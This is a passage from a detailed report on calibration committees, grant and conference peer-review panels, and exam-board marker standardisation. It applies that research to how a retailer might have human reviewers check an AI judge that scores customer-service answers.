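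Jackson and colleagues attributed over 49% of the variation in supervisors' ratings to the rater and over 27% to general performance. They calculated that if even a moderate part of the rater's share is real information, the ratings are considerably more reliable than the usual figures imply. They did not measure that part directly but estimated it from research on assessment centres, where trained observers watch people do exercises.

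Reviewers of an AI judge all read the same text, so less of their disagreement comes from having seen different evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional reliability estimates of around 0.8 for jobs in which two raters watch the same person at the same time. Their calibration meeting would therefore have less disagreement to remove and less private information to share than an employer's meeting does.

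### Ratings before and after the meeting

*Let's Talk it Out* (Speer, Tenbrink and Schwendeman, 2019) examined calibration in two field studies and compared ratings from before and after the meetings. Afterwards, the ratings were less lenient, depended less on the individual rater and correlated more strongly with other measures of job performance. Managers associated the meetings with a clearer common standard, more accountability and more information to base their ratings on.

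The stronger correlation comes closest to showing that calibration improves accuracy in a real workplace. But Speer and colleagues acknowledge that participants discussed those other measures in the meetings. If a committee moves a salesperson's rating towards their revenue, the rating will correlate more with revenue even if the committee has overlooked that a poor sales territory lowered it.

Speer and colleagues reply that employers usually want ratings to match such measures, and that the ratings also became less lenient and less dependent on the rater. But a committee could produce both changes just by lowering generous supervisors' ratings to a common average, so they don't show whether accuracy improved. The retailer could run a cleaner test by withholding one measure from the panel, such as whether the customer had to write in again. It could then check whether the panel's adjusted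 scores predict that measure better than the AI's original scores do.

In a laboratory, researchers can know the true score. In *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives*, Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner (2024) had some participants work at counting the 7s in blocks of random digits, while others, as supervisors, estimated how many blocks each worker had solved. Supervisors couldn't see the true number, but received a signal equal to it plus a random error with a standard deviation of three blocks.

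Some supervisors worked alone and saw one signal. Others worked in panels of three, with each member seeing a different signal. Panel members chatted for two and a half minutes and earned money only if they all submitted the same rating. A third set of supervisors worked alone but saw all three signals. The table shows how far, on average, the ratings were from the true number of blocks.

| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
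|---|---|---|
| One supervisor with one signal | 2.12 | 2.37 |
| Three supervisors with one signal each | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| One supervisor with three signals | 1.73 | 1.52 |

In the later rounds, panels were significantly more accurate than supervisors with one signal. Supervisors who had all three signals did about as well as the panels, so the gain came from the extra information rather than the conversation. Averaging the three signals would give an expected error of about 1.4 blocks, lower than that of either the panels or the supervisors with three signals.

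Discussion had little chance to help in the experiment, because the supervisors didn't know the workers, so they had no favourites, and had no reason to disagree about what counted as good work. Ockenfels and colleagues suggest that discussion might matter more where some raters are biased. Still, before the retailer pays for a panel, it could test whether one reviewer with the company policy, the order history and the full exchange does just as well.

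### Lower ratings, closer together

The most detailed evidence on how committees change ratings comes from *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019), which used three years of records from the internal audit department of a large multinational. According to Emory Business, 110 supervisors gave more than 1,300 ratings to over 680 employees, and 12 committees then reviewed the ratings.

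The committees changed 25% of the ratings. Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process* reports that about 80% of the changes were reductions. The reductions were also larger than the increases. Committees tended to lower ratings from generous supervisors and raise ratings from strict ones, which made ratings more consistent across supervisors.

A committee removing bias would do that, but a committee that treats a high average as a sign of leniency will also penalise a supervisor whose team really is better. *Why do performance evaluations become biased*, a summary of research by Jasmijn Bol and colleagues, warns that calibration can align the overall distribution of ratings with management's goals without necessarily making individual ratings more accurate.

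Comparing ratings before and after a meeting may also overstate how much the committee improves them. Patterson's *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* reports an online experiment in which participants who expected a committee of peers to review their ratings rated low performers more leniently than those who didn't. Guidance on how many employees should get each rating weakened this effect. So committees may partly be correcting leniency that the expectation of a meeting caused. This might apply less to the multinational, whose committees generally consisted of managers one level above the supervisors. An AI judge would not inflate its scores in this way unless its instructions mentioned the review.

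The multinational's committees lowered ratings and also made them more alike. In an invented example, a committee reviews 20 employees with four 5s, eight 4s, six 3s and two 2s. It lowers two of the 5s to 4 and two of the 4s to 3, and raises one of the 2s to 3. The average drops from 3.70 to 3.55, and the standard deviation from 0.90 to 0.74. The number of employees with a 3 or a 4 rises from 14 to 17. Karen Sedatole, who co-wrote the study, told Emory Business that employers risk losing outstanding employees who see that their ratings are the same as everyone else's.

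However, a smaller spread can be harmless. Suppose a lenient supervisor gives three employees 5, 4 and 3, and a strict supervisor gives 3, 2 and 1 to three others who perform at the same three levels. If the committee changes both sets to 4, 3 and 2, the overall standard deviation falls from 1.29 to 0.82, but only the difference in strictness has disappeared. Bunching does harm when it hides differences between employees on the same team, for example when a 5 and a 4 both become a 4. To tell which has happened, an organisation should look at the spread within each supervisor's ratings as well as the overall spread.

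AI judges can also bunch their scores. On a nine-point scale, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Lyu and Thompson tested, gave work an average score only 0.12 points higher than human workers did. Yet the share of work it rated acceptable was 17.3 percentage points higher, because its scores were closer together and many fell near the pass mark. A panel that checked only the average would have missed this, so the retailer should also check what share of answers falls below 60, its threshold for a follow-up call.

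### Whose ratings the committee leaves alone

Demeré and colleagues found that calibration committees were less likely to change the ratings of employees further below them in the hierarchy. The researchers interpret this as sensible deference to supervisors, who know more about these employees than the committee does. But it also means that supervisors' mistakes in rating these employees are more likely to go uncorrected.

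Some supervisors avoid changes to their ratings for worse reasons. Bol and colleagues examined the ratings of 737 employees at the Brazilian company where supervisors were strategic about the information they shared. Supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny and defend their ratings had fewer of them changed. They also gave higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for employees' performance.

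*Why do performance evaluations become biased* explains that these were supervisors with more influence in the organisation or with informal allies, such as colleagues from the same functional area. Committee members generally changed more ratings when they knew more about one another's employees, but this was less true for influential supervisors. Some members may therefore have kept quiet about what they knew.

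Sparing an influential supervisor's team can hurt other employees. If management wants a certain distribution of ratings, the committee has to lower ratings on other teams instead. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* (Bol, de Aguiar and Lill, 2019), an earlier version of the research, warns employers not to overestimate the accuracy of calibrated ratings when they decide on promotions. The summary of Bol's research suggests adding senior managers to the committee, training raters to use a common standard and having HR staff watch for unfair patterns in the changes.

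Panel members might have ties to the agents whose answers an AI judge scores, though not to the judge itself. If the agents' manager sits on the panel, the retailer should compare how often the panel raises scores for that manager's agents and for everyone else's. It should also be wary of setting a target for the number of adjustments. Bol and colleagues describe pressure on committees to make enough changes, and a panel under similar pressure might alter correct scores to show that it is doing its job.

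### Holding supervisors to account

A committee that reviews ratings also learns about the people who gave them. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, studied 952 supervisors at a professional-services firm between 2010 and 2012. Supervisors and partners first met to settle the ratings of junior staff. Committee members compared the supervisor's view with ratings from the employee's projects and with their own experience of working with the employee. The supervisors then left, and the remaining members decided the supervisors' ratings and promotions.

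Grabner and colleagues found that supervisors who inflated ratings were more likely to receive lower ratings themselves. When the committee reduced a supervisor's ratings by more than the average, the supervisor's probability of receiving a 3 or lower out of 5 rose by 13%. It rose by 37% for supervisors who had submitted ratings in advance only for their best-performing staff, which might have been an attempt to hide the weaker ones. The 37% figure is based on few cases, because only about 6% of 471 yearly records showed this behaviour.

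Supervisors who distinguished more between their employees were more likely to be promoted. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of supervisors on this measure raised the probability of promotion by about 28%. One partner told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates".

The researchers controlled for each supervisor's previous rating, project ratings, revenue and overtime, so the pattern is unlikely to arise just because weaker supervisors are also worse raters. But they couldn't observe motives, and a supervisor whose ratings the committee reduced might have been honestly mistaken. Rewarding a wide spread of ratings is also risky, because a supervisor with an evenly good team could gain by giving someone an undeserved 2. Grabner and colleagues argue that a wide spread is hard to fake because low ratings lead to unpleasant confrontations.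 But the supervisor's discomfort is a weak safeguard, because the employee loses most from a false low rating.

Supervisors seem to adapt to what committees want. In *Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, Demeré and colleagues report that when a committee raised an employee's rating, the supervisor's own rating of that employee rose by about as much the next year, but when a committee lowered a rating, the supervisor's came down only part of the way.

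At the professional-services firm, supervisors whose ratings the committee had reduced substantially were about 50% less likely to have them reduced substantially again the next year. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually generous one. Supervisors may also have learned what the committee would accept without becoming better at judging performance.

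### When an algorithm suggests the rating

Using a language model to rate employees doesn't necessarily remove leniency. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that language models were systematically lenient when they used a generic rating scale. The models made more distinctions when they rated several cases together and when the prompt specified a distribution. With five applications in one prompt, the ratings matched the requested distribution quite closely. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), which summarises the research, adds that AI did much better than human raters when it had objective performance data.

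Scoring cases together gives a model some of the benefit a committee gets from seeing all the ratings side by side. The retailer could test this by having its AI judge score five answers at once. Requiring the scores to follow a set distribution is riskier, because the judge would have to give one of the five agents a low score even if all of them handled their customers well. The spread of scores would then look healthy even though the low score was wrong.

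BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes a controlled experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys on managers who received performance ratings from an algorithm. When managers could choose whether to follow the algorithm, their wish to protect working relationships reintroduced the bias it was supposed to eliminate. In employers' calibration meetings, a committee with some distance from the employee corrects the rating of a supervisor who is close to them. When a manager adjusts an AI's rating, the person close to the employee makes the correction instead. If the retailer wants reviewers to correct its AI judge, it should choose people who don't work with the agents concerned.

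### What would still work with an AI judge

The managers in Speer and colleagues' study associated calibration with a common standard, more information and more accountability. The common standard is the easiest of these to transfer to AI judges, although it works differently there. A committee can spot a strict supervisor by comparing supervisors with one another, but a retailer with only one AI judge can compare it only with its reviewers or an expert.

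Lyu and Thompson tested 33 versions of AI judges, and 29 of them scored work lower on average than human workers did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest, averaging 3.23 points below the workers on the nine-point scale. Rescaling can correct an average difference like that without a meeting, but people still have to decide what the standard should be, such as whether an agent who correctly refuses a refund has solved the customer's problem.

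Reviewers can add information only if they have some that the AI judge lacked. At the professional-services firm, committee members had worked with the employees on different projects. Three reviewers who read the same transcript as the AI judge add much less, though one may notice a sentence that the others missed. The retailer could make a panel more useful by giving one reviewer the order history and another the record of what the customer did next. If this extra information changes many scores, the retailer should consider giving it to the AI judge as well.

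Accountability is the part of calibration meetings that carries over least to AI judges. Supervisors have a reason to prepare if they expect questions from a committee, and a reason to rate honestly if they want a promotion, but neither reason applies to an AI judge.

Career incentives could still apply to the people around the AI judge. The retailer could make a named manager responsible for the judge's error rate and for fixing the faults the panel finds. It could also hold the reviewers to account by comparing their blind ratings with an expert's on seeded cases. Grabner and colleagues point out that these incentives don't require a committee, as long as senior managers can observe how people rate. A single reviewer whose work somebody checks could therefore be as careful as a panel.

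## Does panel discussion make peer review more reliable?

An employer rarely puts the same employee before two calibration committees, so nobody finds out whether another committee would have given the same rating. Research funders and scientific conferences have occasionally tested this by sending the same work to separate panels. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but did little or nothing to increase it between panels.

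### How a grant panel reaches a score

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses panels of scientists to score grant applications. NIH says that by law at least three reviewers must read each application. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) describe the rest of the procedure in *Your comments are meaner than your score*. Each of the three assigned reviewers writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). An NIH official averages the three scores, and the panel discusses only the better-scored half of the applications.

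At the meeting, the three reviewers announce their scores and summarise their critiques, and then the whole panel discusses the application. Afterwards, the three announce their final scores and everyone else scores the application privately. NIH expects the private scores to stay between the lowest and highest of the three announced ones, and a member who goes outside that range has to say so. The final score is the average of all the members' scores multiplied by ten.

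Suppose the three reviewers' final scores are 3, 3 and 4. A panel member who thinks the application deserves a 6 can give it a 4 without comment, or give it a 6 and tell the panel. Some of the agreement in the final scores therefore comes from the rule that members must declare scores outside the reviewers' range, rather than from persuasion.

Scores change during panel meetings. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared the average preliminary score with the final score for 1,395 NIH applications, which were then scored from 1.0 to 5.0. The correlation was 0.78, and 80% of final scores stayed within the range of the three preliminary ones. But about 13% of applications scored well enough for possible funding and moved by at least 0.15 points, which could have changed the funding decision. One application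 improved from 2.60 to 1.43, and another worsened from 1.70 to 2.90. Some of this movement comes from adding voters, since only three of each panel's 20 to 35 members had given preliminary scores. The comparison can't show whether the changes made the scores more accurate.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Agreement within a panel is how close its members' scores are to one another, while agreement between panels is how close separate panels' scores are for the same case. The retailer needs agreement between panels, because an answer's score shouldn't depend on which three reviewers were on duty.

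Reviewers on a panel can reach perfect agreement with each other in very different ways. Suppose two panels of three reviewers rate the same answer, and each reviewer's blind rating is typically off by 8 points, independently of the others. The table shows three possible outcomes when the reviewers talk.

| What the discussion does | Spread within each panel afterwards | Typical error of a panel's score | Typical gap between the two panels |
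|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to the average of the blind ratings | 0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Everyone adopts one member's rating, whoever is right | 0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| The panel finds and corrects half of the average's error | 0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Someone watching only one panel couldn't tell which of these had happened. Comparing the two panels over many answers would show which, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both shared.

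Pier and colleagues ran such a test with 42 scientists who had reviewed for NIH. They formed four panels of 8 to 12 members and gave them a common pool of 25 real cancer research applications, most of which went to three or four of the panels. The table shows the average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, all 25 applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
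| Before discussion, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| After discussion, the three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| After discussion, the whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.090 to 0.665, while agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052, slightly worse than chance. For example, one application had a preliminary average of 2.0 in one panel and 3.3 in another. The first panel gave it a final score of 20, and the second gave it 50.

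The fall in agreement between panels, from 0.231 to −0.052, is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures cover different sets of applications. The first includes applications that scored too poorly to be discussed, while the second covers only those that a panel discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was −0.012 before discussion and −0.052 after it, so it stayed close to zero.

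Pier and colleagues also looked at the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The range of the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Selection might explain part of this increase. Each panel discussed only applications to which it had given a good preliminary average score, which kept the preliminary averages close together, but the final scores had no such restriction.

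There are other reasons for caution. There were only four panels, and no funding depended on the scores. NIH had funded all 25 applications, either at the first attempt or after revision, so there were no very weak applications for reviewers to agree on. A narrow range of quality lowers alpha, just as it lowers the intraclass correlation. On the other hand, 78% of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey rated the meeting very similar or identical to a real one. The evidence that agreement rose within panels is also stronger than the evidence that it fell between them, because the three assigned reviewers' scores moved closer together in all four panels.

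*Exploring the potential role of community engagement* reports a smaller comparison in which two panels received the same scores and comments from the same original reviewers. Both panels discussed four of the same proposals, but they described the strengths and weaknesses differently and made different scoring decisions on all four. These differences arose after the written reviews, but they may be due as much to membership as to discussion, because one panel had only scientists and the other also had community members.

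### How a panel decides what a score means

Reviewers can give the same work different scores because they disagree about its quality or because they use the scale differently. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports both problems. The study's 43 reviewers showed no agreement about the quality of 25 applications. They also showed no agreement in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, despite receiving the same instructions.

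In a meeting, reviewers try to agree on what the scores mean. Pier and colleagues call this discussion of the scoring, rather than the application, "score calibration talk". Sometimes reviewers explain their own scores, for example by admitting that a 4 was probably generous. Sometimes they challenge someone else's, as in the remark that gave the 2017 study its title, "Your comments are meaner than your score".

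In one panel, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair challenged them, saying that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score (lower is better). One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately followed. Under NIH's rule, everyone else should then have given a 5 too, and the panel's final score was 50. Another panel, whose three reviewers had started from the same preliminary average of 3.0, gave the same application 30.

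The chair may well have been right that 4 was too generous for an application with such problems. But if only one panel hears the correction, it becomes stricter than the others, and the applicants it happens to review are at a disadvantage.

Pier and colleagues counted 71 instances of this talk, of which 15 were challenges. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.978. Reviewers' comments on their own scores were barely correlated with score changes (0.107). With only four panels, these correlations are fragile, and a panel with more to disagree about would probably have more challenges and more score changes anyway.

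*Laughter and the Chair* (2019), a follow-up by Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, examined social pressures such as the chair's influence and laughter in the five cases where a reviewer declared a new score immediately after score calibration talk. Five cases can illustrate how such pressure works, but they can't show how common it is.

Panel members may not experience a chair's influence as pressure. In interviews for *Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?*, Australian reviewers all wanted a strong chair who would keep the discussion fair, and none felt that the chair had unduly influenced an outcome. But a chair could run a fair meeting and still set a standard that other panels don't use.

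To make standards more consistent across panels, Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel the same applications to score as a benchmark, or moving reviewers between groups so that scoring norms spread. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, propose teaching chairs and review officers how panels develop their own norms. The retailer could open each session with the same few expert-scored answers, and the facilitator could refer back to them whenever someone argues about what a 60 means.

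### Discussion compared with plain averaging

Two panels should agree more closely than two individuals even if nobody speaks, because a panel's score combines several opinions. To find out what discussion adds, researchers have to compare how closely panels' scores agree after discussion with how closely the averages of their reviewers' scores agreed before it.

In a 2012 experiment, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Pier and colleagues describe the experiment as a notable exception in a field that had mostly studied single panels. Two reviewers in each panel scored each application on a six-point scale, then the whole panel discussed it and gave its own score. Agreement between the two panels' scores after discussion was 0.23, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for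 near misses. Kappa was also 0.23 when the researchers instead averaged each pair of reviewers' scores from before the discussion.

The two panels' scores differed by at least two points for 26% of applications after discussion, but for only 14% when the researchers used plain averages. This comparison favours averaging because averages bunch in the middle of the scale, so they are less likely to be far apart. If two reviewers give 2 and 5, for instance, the average is 3.5, while a panel might settle on either number. Kappa allows for this bunching, so it gives a fairer comparison, and it was 0.23 for both methods. However, the 95% confidence interval for the discussed scores ran from 0.08 to 0.39, so discussion may have helped or harmed reliability somewhat.

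*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger test at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2021, the conference sent a random 10% of its papers to two independent committees. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment. In each committee, they wrote reviews, read the authors' reply and discussed the paper online, and then a more senior scientist recommended whether to accept it.

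The committees disagreed about accepting 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had also run this experiment in 2014, when the organisers chose about 170 of 1,678 submissions for review by two committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 26% of those papers.

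In the 2021 data, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 before the authors' reply and the discussion to 0.586 afterwards. If each committee had three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that adding a fourth to each would have raised the correlation to about 0.64, a much larger gain than the reply and the discussion produced together. The experiment may understate their value a little, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper.

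Agreement inside a committee was no guarantee either. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Agreement was especially poor for rare verdicts. One committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A panel that checks an AI judge is often looking for something rare, such as a serious breach of policy. Even if its members agree about what they found, another panel might have flagged different cases.

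Another conference experiment helps explain why discussion adds so little to the average. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the group. They selected 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, another machine-learning conference, that seemed borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to start the online discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to start it for the other half.

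Not everyone complied, but the requests strongly affected who opened the discussion. Those who did had given an average initial score of 4.03 out of 6 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the positive group and 25% in the negative group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). If the opening opinion had swayed the other reviewers, the positive group should have had more acceptances.

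The reviewers moved towards the average of their initial scores. The spread of scores on a paper shrank by about a fifth, while the average across all papers barely changed. This resembles the first row of the table of invented panels, in which everyone ends up at the average and the panel does no better than averaging the initial scores in a spreadsheet. The resemblance may not hold for every paper, because increases on some could have cancelled out decreases on others.

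These reviewers had all submitted a written review and a score before they saw anyone else's. That may have kept the first speaker from swaying them, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group without such reviews. The first speaker might also have more influence in a spoken meeting than in an online exchange.

Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between reviewers from different pairs. The reviewers' task is closer to checking an AI judge than grant review is, because they assessed completed work instead of predicting whether a project would succeed.

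Reviewers sometimes agree well before they meet. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the experts who assessed applications for these European research grants gave independent scores that agreed closely with each other and with the score they later settled on in a consensus meeting. In such cases, a meeting has little disagreement to remove. Because the study compared experts' scores with their own group's consensus, it doesn't show whether a different group would have reached the same score.

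### Feedback and training instead of a meeting

If reviewers differ mainly because some are stricter than others, telling them so might be enough to bring their scores closer. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers at Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder of health projects, to receive either an individual report, which compared their average and spread of scores with the whole committee's, or only a general report about the committee.

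The individual reports made no detectable difference to how closely reviewers agreed about a proposal's quality. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers' scores fell from 2.2 to 1.9 in the group with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the group with general feedback. The general report also showed how the committee's scores were distributed, so it may have helped reviewers adjust too. Because every group received feedback, the trial can't separate the effect of feedback from that of another year's experience. Reviewers liked the individual reports, and 17 of the 18 who answered wanted one again.

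Hesselberg and colleagues point out that a reviewer who learns that they are strict still doesn't know which proposals they have underrated. The same would be true of the retailer's reviewers. If one of them learned they were strict and added 6 points to every score, the answers would stay in the same order, as they do when the retailer rescales its AI judge's scores.

Training can improve how reviewers use a scoring scale. Hesselberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Sattler and colleagues in which reviewers who took a short online course reached a reliability of 0.89, against 0.61 for those who only received written information. But the participants were given criteria that matched particular scores and had to assign the right scores, rather than review proposals. This tests whether people know what each score means, which is easier than deciding which score a proposal deserves.

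The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), casts further doubt on correcting individual reviewers. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would take roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Stable differences between reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in how much they disagreed, while differences between applications explained 24.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The researchers conclude that changing reviewers' behaviour alone is unlikely to help much, and that clearer criteria and more structured forms would bring modest gains.

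The 3.1% probably understates how much strictness matters, because it measures only the size of reviewers' disagreements, not their direction. Suppose two reviewers score each application, and half of all reviewers always score a point too high and the other half a point too low. Every reviewer would disagree with their partners by the same amount on average. Stable differences between reviewers would explain none of the variation in disagreement, even though strictness caused all of it. The retailer should still check whether some reviewers are consistently stricter than others.

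### What agreement statistics leave out

Defenders of discussion can reply that agreement is the wrong test, because kappa and alpha don't measure some of the benefits of discussion. It can correct a factual mistake, bring in expertise that the assigned reviewers lack, and make people answer for their judgements.

Correcting a mistake can even reduce agreement between panels. Suppose two panels are about to give an answer 85 because nobody has noticed that it promises a refund within 60 days. Someone on one panel then remembers the 30-day rule, and that panel lowers its score to 40. The gap between the panels grows from 0 to 45 points, even though one panel has corrected its mistake. So some discussions in NIH-style panels may be useful despite the low agreement between panels.

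The NeurIPS experiment offers some evidence that such mistakes happen. After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior members of each committee the other committee's reviews and discussion. Some disagreements arose because one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed.

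That is a good argument for having more readers and passing on what they find, but a weaker one for holding a meeting, since a reviewer working alone can find an incorrect proof and write it down. The other committee's arguments also changed few minds. In a survey about the disputed papers, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision and only 7% said the other committee had been right. But people may be reluctant to abandon a decision they have already made, so sharing objections beforehand might work better.

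The evidence on missing expertise is harder to interpret. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder that involved patients and other stakeholders as well as scientists. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the first phase of review were still in the top 25 after the second. The review takes this as a sign that patients and stakeholders influenced the decisions. But NeurIPS had a similar turnover just from replacing one set of machine-learning reviewers with another, so the change doesn't prove that the new members contributed knowledge.

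Experts also don't necessarily agree more than other reviewers. In Hesselberg and colleagues' data from 2026, reviewers whom funders chose for their specialist knowledge disagreed by about 15% more than average, after allowing for other factors. They might have noticed different things, which would make it worth hearing all of them, or they might have had stronger personal preferences.

The evidence for accountability comes mostly from what participants say. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, 71% of reviewers called discussion very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome. But influence can be good or bad, and some respondents complained that a forceful reviewer could decide whether a borderline application succeeded. Pier and colleagues cite research in which people who had to explain their decisions to others conformed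 more to the majority. Having to give reasons might therefore make reviewers both more careful and less independent.

Written reasons provide some accountability without a meeting. At NeurIPS, the scientist who recommends a decision has to explain it to the authors, including how the reviews and discussion contributed. The retailer could likewise require a written reason for every adjustment, let reviewers read one another's reasons after their blind ratings, and hold a meeting only if an important disagreement remained.

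For grants, the most important question is whether discussion helps panels choose better research. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* found that peer review as a whole is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". A funder may have to wait years to learn whether a panel was right, but the retailer can check its refund policy and the customer's order the same day. It can then count how many of the AI judge's mistakes a discussion corrects, how many of those the blind ratings had already exposed, and how many correct scores the discussion changes to wrong ones.

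## How do exam boards keep many markers consistent?

Separate grant panels can settle on different standards without anyone noticing. An exam board has to prevent this, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the paper. Ofqual (2025), the exam regulator in England, told a member of parliament that tens of thousands of examiners mark exams there each year, with an average of 10 years' experience. The boards train these examiners to match the marks of a few senior examiners, and then keep testing whether they do.

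### Training and checking the markers

Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' answers and decide the mark each deserves, which boards call the definitive mark. They may confer or work alone, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*. Markers then usually attend a standardisation meeting. Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2009), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, describe how the principal examiner briefs everyone and leads a discussion of how the mark scheme applies to particular answers. Each marker then marks another batch of answers, which a senior examiner checks. Markers who are still inaccurate get more training, and the board removes them if their marking doesn't improve.

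The checks continue during live marking. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, explains how four exam boards use seeded cases. About 5% of the answers a marker receives already have a definitive mark, and the marker can't tell which ones. A marker whose score is within a set tolerance of the definitive mark continues marking. Otherwise, the board may offer guidance, retrain the marker or stop them from marking. The student receives the definitive mark for a seeded answer, even if the marker's score differs.

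An exam board needs several seeded answers to tell a bad marker from an unlucky one. Suppose a marker gets 200 answers a day, ten of them seeded, and normally misses the tolerance on 10% of the seeded ones. The marker then gets tired and starts missing it on 30%. A rule that stops anyone who misses it on three or more of the ten has a 62% chance of catching this on the first day, but it would also stop the marker on 7% of normal days.

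Seeded answers can also mislead the board. Rhead and colleagues point out that if most markers give a different mark from the definitive one, the definitive mark might be wrong. Markers may also remember a seeded answer, and a board that seeded only easy answers would make its marking look better than it is. The same problems would arise when testing people who review an AI judge.

Most on-screen marking also splits up each paper, so different people mark a student's answers to different questions. Suppose a paper has ten questions, and half of all markers are half a mark too strict on every question while the rest are half a mark too generous. A student whose whole paper goes to a strict marker loses five marks. If ten randomly chosen markers take one question each, the typical error is only 1.6 marks. An AI judge that scored every question would remove this protection, because it would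 be equally strict throughout the paper and its errors would add up.

### Why essays fare worse than mathematics

Rhead and colleagues analysed 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all on seeded answers. The exams were GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 or 18. The researchers estimated how likely a student was to get the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. The table shows the average probability for a single exam paper.

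| Subject | Probability of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.86 |
| Biology | 0.79 |
| French | 0.74 |
| Psychology | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.60 |
| Economics | 0.58 |
| History | 0.51 |
| English literature | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 |

Most mathematics questions are worth few marks and have an objectively correct answer. In an essay, one examiner may give more credit for an original argument and another may take off more for thin evidence, and both may be applying the mark scheme reasonably. The boards record only one definitive mark per answer, so these figures count the other reasonable marks as errors. A three-mark difference also changes more grades if the grade boundaries are six marks apart than if they are twelve apart.

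The probability of getting the definitive grade is higher for whole qualifications, ranging from 0.52 for English language and literature to 0.96 for mathematics, because errors on different papers partly cancel out. In every subject, the probability of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. If three papers are each worth 80 marks and have a typical error of 4 marks, or 5%, the total has a typical error of 6.9 marks out of 240, or 2.9%. The retailer would likewise judge its agents more accurately if it averaged their scores over many answers.

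### Does the standardisation meeting help?

Raikes and colleagues tested standardisation meetings with 24 psychology examiners, half of them new and half experienced. They randomly assigned half of each group to attend a meeting. All the examiners received written explanations of the mark scheme, practised on sample answers and had a phone call with a team leader about their own marking. Those at the meeting discussed one practice batch in person, while the rest read the team leader's comments on it.

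The table shows how far, on average, examiners' marks were from the team leader's. Each essay was marked out of 12. The post-training figures are adjusted for differences between the groups before training.

| | Before training | After training with a meeting | After training without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-mark questions | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Four-mark question | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
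| Essays | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Similar essays not covered in training | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.35 |

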